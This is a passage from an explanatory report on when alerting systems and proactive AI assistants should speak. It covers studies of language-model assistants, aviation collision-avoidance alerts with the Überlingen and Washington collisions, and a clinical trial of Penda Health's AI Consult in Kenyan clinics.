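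Showing the AI's confidence as a number on every case has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to read. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer. High confidence slightly worsened their performance, probably because they checked less. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this shift partly persisted when they worked alone again. Feedback on their answers weakened the effect.

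One compromise is to show the action by default and keep the number in a fixed place where the person can check it at a glance or by pressing a key. A doctor whose examination contradicts "treat now" has a reason to check the number, and most others can act without checking it. Staff can see all the numbers in training and when they review cases. They also need to know that "treat now" means a chance of at least 75%, or they may treat a message without a number as certain.

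## Assistants that speak without being asked

Most systems described so far look for one kind of problem, such as a cardiac arrest or a wrong dose. A proactive assistant built on a language model follows a conversation, a screen or a video, and could comment on almost anything in it. Every few seconds it has to decide whether to speak and what to say, and usually it should say nothing. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied 28,058 pauses in conversations, and only 12% of them called for a hint.

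### A fast gate and a slower responder

Large models generally write better advice than small ones, but they are slow and expensive to run on every new sentence or video frame. Many designers therefore use a small model, called the gate, to decide whether to speak, and a larger one, called the responder, to write the message.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe an assistant for meetings, lectures and daily life that can also give quick help without a full response. It handles each new piece of transcribed speech like this:

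1. The main model reads the new text, the conversation so far and a short profile of the user. It then outputs one of three labels: silent, fast intervention or full assistance.
2. After "silent", the system shows nothing and waits for more text.
3. After "fast intervention", the same model answers at once from the conversation alone, for example by explaining a term that someone has just used.
4. After "full assistance", the system summarises the recent conversation and searches its long-term records about the user. A smaller model picks out the relevant records. The main model then writes its advice, or stays silent if the records don't justify any.

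In tests, the main model took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per turn, Gemini 3 Flash took 3.2 to 4.4 seconds, and GPT-5 mini took 7.1 to 8.4 seconds.

In PASK, one model both decides whether to speak and writes the answer. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system that watches live video and gives these jobs to separate models. The gate, which decides, has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the responder, which writes, has 27 billion. In a speed test, the gate took a median of 0.15 seconds to decide, not counting the time to prepare the images. The responder processes the same video continuously, so it can start writing as soon as the gate triggers. Its first words appeared after about 1.1 seconds, whereas GPT-6, Gemini and Claude took 15 to 20 seconds over the internet.

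The gate is fast partly because it skips areas of the picture that have hardly changed since the last frame. Together, its shortcuts changed about 1 decision in 74. That loss is small on average, but it would matter if a skipped change was the first sign of danger.

A responder can also correct some of the gate's mistakes. In *LLAMAPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that whispers one to three words into the user's ear, and trained its responder to output nothing if the gate had triggered needlessly. The responder can't correct a miss, because it produces nothing until the gate triggers. If there is time for the second check, a designer can therefore set the gate's threshold low and let the responder reject needless triggers. Both models also need to see the hints already given, because without them the system tended to repeat the same hint a moment later.

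### What the system tries to maximise

Xie and colleagues write the goal as an expected total over all future steps:

expected sum of γ^t × (help at step t − λ × interruption at step t)

This applies the expected-value rule for a single alert repeatedly. The weight λ sets how much help is needed to make up for an interruption. If a hint brings 3 units of help and 2 of interruption, it is worth giving when λ is 1 but not when λ is 2. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less.

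Tang and colleagues point out that γ means little unless the length of a step is known. In PASK's tests, a step lasted about 30 seconds, so with γ at 0.99, events 50 minutes away would count 37% as much as events now. In a system that decided five times a second, the same γ would give that weight to events 20 seconds away, and almost no weight to the chance that an interruption now makes the user less attentive in ten minutes.

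Xie and colleagues trained PASK on substitutes for this goal. They first trained the model to imitate labelled examples, then rewarded it for correct formatting, appropriate timing, and advice that a language model rated as necessary, plausible and close to what the user wanted. The reward did not measure how much an interruption disturbed anyone.

### Where the labels come from

Much of the training material for these assistants is synthetic. For PASK, language models simulated 100,000 examples and inferred after each turn what the listener might need. Xie and colleagues then added 2,100 real sessions, for which participants or others who knew the subject corrected the labels. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues had Claude write whole dialogues, including the hints.

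ProAgent's labels come from 20,258 videos. They mark when a warning would have been useful, based on each full video, including the outcome. The gate's input covered only what had happened up to each moment.

Moments when an assistant should have stayed silent are harder to label than moments when it should have spoken. An unmarked moment in a transcript may mean that silence was right, or that nobody considered speaking. Yang, Liang and colleagues therefore used only confirmed periods of silence. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues took the responder's examples of silence from points at least two turns away from any hint. Both methods make the labels more reliable but remove many borderline moments, which the system will still face in use.

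A conversation may also have several good moments to speak, or people may disagree about them. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) introduces a test based on unscripted group chats whose participants judged the timing. The test accepts more than one moment as correct and treats lasting disagreement as a real difference between people rather than labelling error.

### Scoring the decision to speak

Researchers in this field call the positive predictive value "precision" and the hit rate "recall". They often combine the two in a score called F1:

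F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Counting false interventions alone would reward a system that hardly speaks. In one of the ProAgent tests, an older system called Dispider made only one false intervention every 20 minutes, but its F1 score was 1%.

The score also depends on how exact the timing must be. When Chen, Batchelder and colleagues required a hint at exactly the labelled turn, 24% of their gate's hints on one set of dialogues counted as false, but only 6% did when they allowed one turn either way. Many of the false hints were therefore just one turn early or late, and might have been just as useful.

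Good timing doesn't guarantee good advice. Based on Talukder and Haque's figures, their two-model system spoke about 3,680 times. About 2,820 of those moments called for a hint, and the other 860 or so were false alarms, about one per conversation. Only about 880 of the well-timed hints matched the expected words exactly, though exact matching is a harsh test because it rejects synonyms.

The PASK benchmark has 3,936 turns from real conversations. For each model, Xie and colleagues measured how often it gave suitable help when someone needed it and how often it stayed silent when nobody did:

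| Model | Help when needed | Silence when not needed | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 93% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 88% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| PASK's trained model | 83% | 85% | 84% |

People needed help on 42% of these turns, so about 80% of the trained model's interventions would be right. In conversations like Talukder and Haque's, where people needed a hint at 12% of pauses, 43% of its interventions would be right if its error rates stayed the same.

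Some models also got worse as a conversation went on, which a test of a few minutes would miss. In the first four turns, Gemini 3 Flash spoke on 4% of the turns when it should have stayed silent, and this rose to 27% by turns 57 to 60. GPT-5 mini became too quiet instead, and its success on turns when it should have helped fell from 80% to 51%.

Yang, Liang and colleagues tested newer models on 200 videos playing in real time. Each system had either a specific goal or only a general role, such as helping someone cook:

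| System | F1, specific goal | False interventions per minute | F1, general role | False interventions per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 | 32% | 2.5 | 26% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 32% | 2.3 | 23% | 0.8 |
| Claude | 36% | 2.1 | 28% | 1.5 |
| ProAgent | 42% | 0.04 | 33% | 0.2 |

Advice that arrived after the useful period counted as both a false intervention and a missed moment, so slower models lost points twice for the same late advice. A test on other videos, with no limit on computing time, produced the opposite ranking. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose a moment within two seconds of the correct one in 80% of 250 cases, GPT-6 in 73%, Claude Fable 5 in 72% and ProAgent's gate in 57%. Although the tasks differed, the most likely explanation is that the large models are better at recognising the right moment but respond too late to use it.

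ProAgent's gate was early in 71 of those 250 cases, late in 10, and silent throughout in 26. Early advice may do little harm if the person can wait for the event, but it is a false alarm if the event never happens.

### Programmers with a proactive assistant

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one. The proactive assistant offered suggestions when the student stopped typing for five seconds, at most every 20 seconds, and immediately after a program failed. Each suggestion first appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or leave closed. Different students used one of three versions:

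| Version | Increase in tests passed | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions that could also edit the code | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The last version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and offered five at a time instead of three. Students still did better with it than with ordinary chat, but many found it distracting, a problem that the number of tests passed would not reveal.

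The study doesn't show that speaking first caused the gain. Only the proactive assistant had access to the student's code, and several students said they preferred it for that reason. A fair comparison would give both assistants the code and let only one start a conversation.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 students each completed three programming tasks, one with an assistant that answered only when asked and two with proactive versions. The proactive assistants did not make the students significantly faster. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that waited, 4.6 for a proactive one, and 3.8 for a proactive one that showed where it was working. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance.

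Students used 53% of the 398 proactive interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. The assistant did best when it stepped in after someone had changed several lines or run the program, which fits earlier research on interrupting at breaks in a task. Inactivity was a poor signal because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also used inactivity but got few complaints at the lower frequency, perhaps because students could ignore a one-line summary more easily than a chat message or a change to their code.

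### Earphones, glasses and groups

In the test of the in-ear assistant, 15 people read a passage and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. They got 37% right without help and 87% with it. They also found the assistant much less disruptive than asking ChatGPT during the interview. Recall questions suit this kind of assistant because one or two words can answer them. The test provides little evidence about advice that the user must weigh against other information.

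Studies of assistants in smart glasses and headsets are also small. Those that Talukder and Haque list had 10 to 20 users each. PASK's learning test compared groups of five, and average quiz scores rose from about 6 without the assistant to between 7 and 7.5 with it. The groups were too small to show whether the gain was real.

There is even less evidence about groups, where a single interruption takes several people's attention. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that speaks up when a group lacks a fact or gets one wrong. It reports that in most earlier research on voice assistants in groups, a hidden person operated the assistant. Such studies can show what people think of interruptions, but not whether software can time them.

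In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on 3,244 moments from recorded and synthetic group discussions. Half called for silence and half for an intervention, such as reminding people of a forgotten deadline. Several language models labelled the recorded moments, and people reviewed 694 disputed or unclear cases. According to a language-model judge, the assistant chose and worded its interventions better than a model that just wrote the next message. No group received the advice, so the test can't show whether it would have improved a group's decisions.

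### Letting the user set the level

An assistant can learn its user's preferences from feedback. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained one on simulated people with different preferences about timing and independence, then adjusted it to each real user. The 34 participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. But feedback can mislead an assistant. Someone who dismisses every message during a rush may teach it to stay silent during the next rush.

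Alternatively, the user can limit how an assistant intervenes. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches the screen and listens while someone explores data. The user can let it help directly, require it to ask first, or keep it silent. The setting is an upper limit, so an assistant allowed to help directly can still ask first or say nothing.

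Sixteen people tried SpotMe for about 90 minutes. Afterwards, seven chose direct help, four chose being asked first, two chose silence, and three said it depended on the situation. People who wanted direct help still expected it to be rare. One found repeated requests for permission tedious, while others wanted to finish a thought before getting help. Nine people let SpotMe keep watching everything, but four of these allowed it only to ask first or stay silent. A quiet mode therefore doesn't have to stop monitoring, and an assistant that has followed the work can answer faster when the user does ask.

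SpotMe also gave a short reason for each intervention, and a log explained many of its decisions to stay silent. Before seeing the log, some participants had thought the silence was a delay. All 16 said that the explanations helped them understand its decisions, but they didn't always agree with the reasons. Some could see that SpotMe had tracked their mouse but didn't know why it had concluded that they were confused.

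### How far this applies to urgent work

None of these studies gave human participants only seconds to decide. The programmers had 20 or 30 minutes per task, and the SpotMe users were exploring freely. Their preferences may not hold in an emergency, where an unwanted interruption can do more harm and a missed warning can be far worse. The performance gains are even less likely to carry over, because the programmers had time to open, test and discard suggestions.

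The delays matter more in urgent work. SpotMe typically needed 13 seconds to decide whether to speak. A response time of 15 to 20 seconds would have used up most or all of the Copenhagen model's 20-second lead over the dispatchers. Asking for permission first would take even longer, unless the system prepared its advice while the question was on the screen.

Frequent false interventions are another obstacle. If PASK's trained model erred at the same rate during a shift where nothing went wrong, it would make a needless intervention about every three and a half minutes. Staff might well start to ignore it, as people did in the experiments on false alarms.

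One SpotMe user who chose silence still wanted it to step in if they were completely misreading the data. An assistant for urgent settings could have a similar quiet mode that blocks ordinary advice but still allows warnings about a short list of dangers agreed in advance. The screen would have to show that quiet mode was on, so that nobody took silence to mean the assistant had checked and found no problems.

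ProAgent's trial with a small robot is the closest test to urgent work, and it included 20 cases of emerging errors or risks. The robot's interventions were off by 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for Gemini 3, 4.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 21.4 for Claude Fable 5. Twenty cases are too few to estimate how often the robot would miss a rare danger.

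## Cockpit alerts: priority, deliberate silence and conflicting advice

Several of an airliner's many alerting systems may go off at once, so regulators rank alerts in advance by how soon the pilots have to act. They also expect designers to switch off some alerts at certain moments. After a collision in 2002, regulators settled whether a pilot should follow a machine or an air traffic controller when their advice conflicts.

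### Three levels of alert

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines three levels for large aircraft. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a certification rule, separates how soon pilots must notice a problem from how soon they must respond:

| Level | Notice | Respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
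| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Perhaps later | Any except red or green |

Cautions are for problems that can wait until the pilots finish what they are doing, as long as the pilots know about them. Advisories are for minor faults that should not interrupt the pilots at all. Graded alerts were useful in the laboratory because each level calls for a different response.

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, since a pilot looking out of the window can miss a light. An advisory normally uses one sense and appears where pilots look from time to time. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), its guidance on the rule, explains that green is unsuitable for advisories because it usually means all is normal. The guidance also limits other uses of red and amber so that pilots don't become used to seeing them.

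Only one alert should sound at a time. Each should normally finish before the next begins, but a more urgent alert can interrupt it if waiting would delay the pilots' response. The interrupted alert may repeat afterwards if the problem remains. A few dangers, such as flying towards the ground, leave pilots too little time to hear a general alarm and then check another display for the details. Each of these dangers has its own voice message or tone, and its own visual alert in front of each pilot.

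The guidance also limits what counts as an alert. If one of several sensors fails and the others can do its job, the pilots may not need to know during the flight.

### Silence during take-off and landing

The FAA recommends that designers inhibit an alert (prevent it from appearing) when the information is unnecessary, when one higher-level alert can replace several caused by the same fault, or when distracting the pilots or prompting them to respond would be dangerous.

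Cockpit systems stay silent about minor faults during take-off mainly because the pilot's response could be dangerous. Late in the take-off run, the aircraft may no longer have enough runway to stop, so braking for a minor fault can cause an accident. It is safer to deal with the fault once the aircraft is in the air. Just before landing, reading a message about a minor fault takes the pilot's attention off the runway. Under the rule for a single alert, the harm from interrupting and the harm from a wrong response are both very high at these moments.

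Pilots can also inhibit an alert themselves, for example before landing with an unusual flap setting that would otherwise trigger it. The display should then clearly show that they have done so. The guidance doesn't recommend the same indication when the system inhibits alerts automatically, so pilots may have to remember from training which alerts are off.

If the alerting system itself fails and keeps sounding, pilots must be able to silence it, but not with a control they could press by reflex. The certification rule also requires a "clear and unmistakable" indication that the alert is off, because pilots could otherwise take a later silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

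### How TCAS works

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, warns pilots of other aircraft without help from controllers or ground radar. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders (automatic radio responders) reply. From successive replies, it estimates:

time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing

Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed estimates the time until they meet. At 5 nautical miles and 600 knots, that is 30 seconds. The estimate can mislead when aircraft close slowly. At half a nautical mile and 20 knots it is 90 seconds, although a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance.

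The most common version on airliners, TCAS II, has two stages:

1. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, or at a distance of 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles, according to an FAA presentation. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour. The pilots should look for the aircraft and prepare for further advice.
2. A resolution advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach and tells the pilots how to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems first agree on compatible manoeuvres, such as one climbing and the other descending. There is no resolution advisory if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

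Despite their names, the first works as a caution and the second as a warning. The times are shorter at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together. TCAS never advises a turn, partly because it can't measure the other aircraft's direction precisely.

Concern about unnecessary alarms shaped TCAS from the start. According to the FAA's introduction to TCAS II, collision warning systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have given so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers judged its advice. In a second trial five years later, pilots could see and follow the advice.

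FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90% but would also cause a few. The estimated reduction depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding the way the system was designed for.

### The heights at which TCAS gives no manoeuvre

TCAS falls silent in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. The US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes these limits in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026):

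| | While descending | While climbing |
|---|---:|---:|
| No resolution advisories | Below 900 feet | Below 1,100 feet |
| No spoken traffic advisories | Below 400 feet | Below 600 feet |

The yellow "TRAFFIC" message still appears below the lower limits. When the system can give only traffic advisories, a cockpit display also shows "TA ONLY", which in effect defers to the pilots for as long as it is shown.

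Engineers chose these limits to prevent nuisance alerts, which follow the system's rules but don't help the pilots. Early versions told pilots of arriving aircraft to avoid aircraft that were waiting on the ground to depart. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove much of this problem, but nobody adjusted the limits.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

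TCAS applies fixed rules to a predicted path. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, because a pilot may level off, turn or climb faster in the next few seconds. Regulators have accepted both systems (Katz, 2025).

The designers assign a very large cost to a near-collision and a small one to each alert, with further costs for changes such as reversing a climb into a descent. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation, it finds the option with the lowest expected cost:

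expected cost of an option = its immediate cost + average of the lowest expected costs in the situations that could follow

The average weights each situation by its probability. A situation includes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time left and the advice already in force.

In an invented example, a near-collision costs 1,000 units and any alert costs 1. The system can alert at 30 seconds or wait until 20 seconds, when the aircraft will be either on course to meet or moving apart:

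| Situation at 20 seconds | Risk if silent | Risk after an alert | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On course to meet | 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 6 |
| Moving apart | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.1 | 1.05 |

The system should alert in the first situation, with a penalty of 6, and stay silent in the second, with a penalty of 0.1. The computer can now work out what to do at 30 seconds. Suppose that an alert at that point leaves a 0.2% risk if the aircraft would have been on course to meet, and no risk otherwise. If the chance of that course is 10%, the average penalty is 0.69 for waiting and 1.2 for alerting, so the system should wait. At 30%, the penalties are 1.87 for waiting and 1.6 for alerting, so it should alert. If the designers doubled the penalty for an alert to 2, the system would wait even at 30%.

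The real calculation covers millions of situations and would take too long in flight, so engineers do it beforehand and store the results in a table. During a flight, ACAS X uses sensor readings to estimate how likely each situation is, weights the stored penalties by those likelihoods and picks the option with the lowest average penalty. The table doesn't change between flights, so regulators can test the one the aircraft will use.

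### Fewer alerts and less risk in simulation

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated close encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advice, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot ignored the advice, it improved safety by about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

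Since risk fell along with the number of alerts, the gain can't come from a higher alert threshold alone.

ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in some respects. It issued a resolution advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, although the encounters without an advisory involved aircraft converging very slowly and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety. In encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before a resolution advisory, compared with 71 times for TCAS. Pilots in those cases would have had little or no time to prepare. TCAS was also slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

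All these figures come from simulations. The European Union (2025) now accepts ACAS Xa as an alternative to the latest TCAS II on larger turbine aircraft, but no airline was using it when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

A related version, ACAS Xo, is for aircraft that are close together on purpose. It adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts when aircraft use parallel runways or when pilots are keeping clear of each other by sight, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

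### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators (BFU) recorded 71 deaths in their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

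The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich at 21:35:19, according to the BFU passages in Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Eleven seconds later, the copilot was urging the captain to "descend hard", and the two aircraft collided almost immediately. TCAS had coordinated its advice to the two crews, but the controller's screen did not show that advice.

Either source of advice would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent one up and the other down, and the controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev below the Boeing. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different sources, and neither crew could know which one the other had chosen. A rule that everyone follows can therefore be safer than leaving each crew to judge which advice seems better.

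International rules had not made the choice clear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's wording was ambiguous, and regulators and manufacturers had interpreted it differently. The BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal's list of the BFU's 21 recommendations also includes showing the advisories automatically on controllers' screens.

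The international rule is now to follow TCAS over the controller. PSA, the airline in the Washington collision, tells its pilots to obey a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the flight. TCAS is a better choice than the controller for these few seconds because it updates quickly and coordinates both aircraft. The controller knows more about the wider traffic, so the rule gives TCAS priority only until the conflict is over.

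In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, the BFU called TCAS a "semi-automatic system" because pilots have only one correct response to a resolution advisory. The pilot still moves the controls and can refuse if the manoeuvre would be dangerous, but has much less to decide than a doctor who receives a recommendation.

Engineers also prepared for pilots who break the rule. A later version of TCAS can reverse its advice in more cases where one aircraft moves the wrong way. According to the FAA, this version also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" because pilots had occasionally responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

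### Washington: a warning without a manoeuvre

On 29 January 2025, a PSA regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport at night collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The collision happened at about 278 feet, far below the height at which TCAS stops advising manoeuvres.

The NTSB worked out which alerts each crew received and which ones other equipment could have given:

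| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Outcome |
|---:|---|---|
| 59 and 35 | A display using broadcast positions could have told the jet's crew where to look | The jet didn't have one |
| 48 | A tablet could have warned the helicopter's crew | Their helmets couldn't receive its sound |
| About 27 | ACAS Xa could have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory | The jet had TCAS |
| 19 | TCAS said "Traffic, traffic" | The jet's crew had no instruction to manoeuvre |

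The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. They were turning towards a short runway in gusty wind, and the NTSB thinks it unlikely that they searched properly for the helicopter. The alert didn't indicate where to look, so they would have had to check a display first. PSA also instructed pilots in its manual not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

The NTSB cites an FAA estimate that pilots need about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and get out of its way. After allowing for that time, the crew had 6 or 7 seconds to find the helicopter against the city lights. An alert at 59 seconds would have given them more than 46 seconds.

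The crew may not have known that TCAS would give no further advice. Investigators asked five PSA pilots for the height at which manoeuvre advice stops, and only one answered correctly. The "TA ONLY" message is little help to a pilot too busy to look at it. A pilot who expects a resolution advisory if the danger is serious may even be reassured when none comes.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower altitude limits. Allowing the systems to advise manoeuvres down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65% with TCAS and more than 90% with ACAS Xa. With its current limits, ACAS Xa would still have advised no manoeuvre. The simulated pilots always obeyed within five seconds, so the risk might have fallen less with real crews.

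The simulations covered one dangerous encounter and none of the harmless ones, so they don't show that the limits should be 300 feet everywhere. Around this airport, helicopters and aeroplanes came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If even a small share of those encounters led to an unnecessary climb, pilots would abandon more landings and controllers would have to fit the aircraft back into the queue. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa and, if so, to require the change on existing aircraft.

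The NTSB also recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners. It wanted traffic advisories to announce the other aircraft's position and displays to show which way that aircraft is moving. It named the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. The probable causes included a helicopter route too close to the approach path, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and an overloaded control tower.

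The controller had an alert too, and responded about six seconds after it began. Pilots had long had different alerts for different degrees of urgency, but the controller's conflict alert looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already separating. In the half hour before the accident, it was audible during 18 of his transmissions. The NTSB cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and recommended that they show how serious the conflict is.

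### What depends on aviation

Airline pilots practise responding to resolution advisories, so they can act on a two-word command. The advice is designed for pilots who respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the advice changes. A new prescribing alert may reach doctors who have never practised responding to it. Even airline training has gaps. PSA's simulators couldn't produce a traffic advisory that showed how far away the other aircraft was but not in which direction.

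TCAS also has a narrow task. It detects one danger and chooses from a short list of vertical manoeuvres, so its designers could set the priority of each message in advance. An assistant that can comment on anything could have such priorities only for a few dangers agreed beforehand.

Aviation's tests are possible because aircraft move predictably. EUROCONTROL built its simulated encounters from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data, and knew fairly well how an aircraft would move after a pilot pulled back on the controls. Medicine rarely has such a reliable model of how a patient will respond, so a table scoring treatments would contain much larger errors. EUROCONTROL still recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, because most of its data came from 2015 and 2016 and future traffic might differ.

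The rule that TCAS prevails depends on TCAS usually having better information in the last half minute before a possible collision than either the controller or a pilot looking out of the window. Doctors more often have information that the software lacks, so a rule to always follow the software could do harm. A hospital can still decide beforehand who settles the matter when the software's advice conflicts with a senior colleague's, and make sure everyone on the team knows.

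## Clinical alerts in practice: a language-model check in Kenyan clinics and other trials

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice, and often has no senior colleague to ask. Since February 2024, a Penda system called AI Consult has used a language model to check these clinicians' work during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda designed the system and reports the first large study of it, which was followed by a randomised trial.

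### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult worked on request. A clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose what to get feedback on and read the model's comments. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of these responses, gave 85 of them one of the top two ratings and found none harmful. But clinicians used the system in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct feedback. A button also does little for clinicians who have overlooked something, because they don't know they need help.

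Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and checks the record after the clinician has entered the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing anything.

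An early design had only the red pop-ups. Penda added the bell to point out less serious problems without interrupting. It added the tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was still coming.

Penda took several attempts to choose when the system should check the record. At first, the check ran when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field in the record. For the same reason, it chose GPT-4o, a fast model, over slower ones that reason at length before answering. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that responses had slowed as more people used the system at once. Engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds.

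In testing, the new trigger could set off a series of red alerts. If an alert about the main complaint appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, clicking on it moved the cursor out of the notes. The system then treated the notes as finished, found them incomplete and produced another red alert. The engineers fixed this by no longer counting a click on an alert as leaving a field.

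Penda sets the alert threshold through the model's written instructions, which include examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always call for a red alert, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also set off red alerts. These were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda made this threshold more lenient.

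### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the system made the same checks but hid the results. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which ones had involved AI.

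The first month was for clinicians to get used to the system, and the main results come from the seven weeks after that. The error rates in this table are estimates, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
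| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. In that month, clinicians who saw the red alerts did little better than those whose alerts the system hid, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red result unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left a red result unresolved and how that compared with their peers. That share fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also just made the system faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

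Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without the tool. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence of learning, but clinicians may partly have learned to write what the checker looks for, since their notes also became longer.

Longer notes could have affected the ratings too. The physicians saw only the written record, so a clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have seemed to make fewer errors. However, the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group, which is hard to attribute to longer notes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group who answered a call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could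 be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings also show how much each colour was worth. This table gives the share of records with an error, according to the last colour the system assigned:

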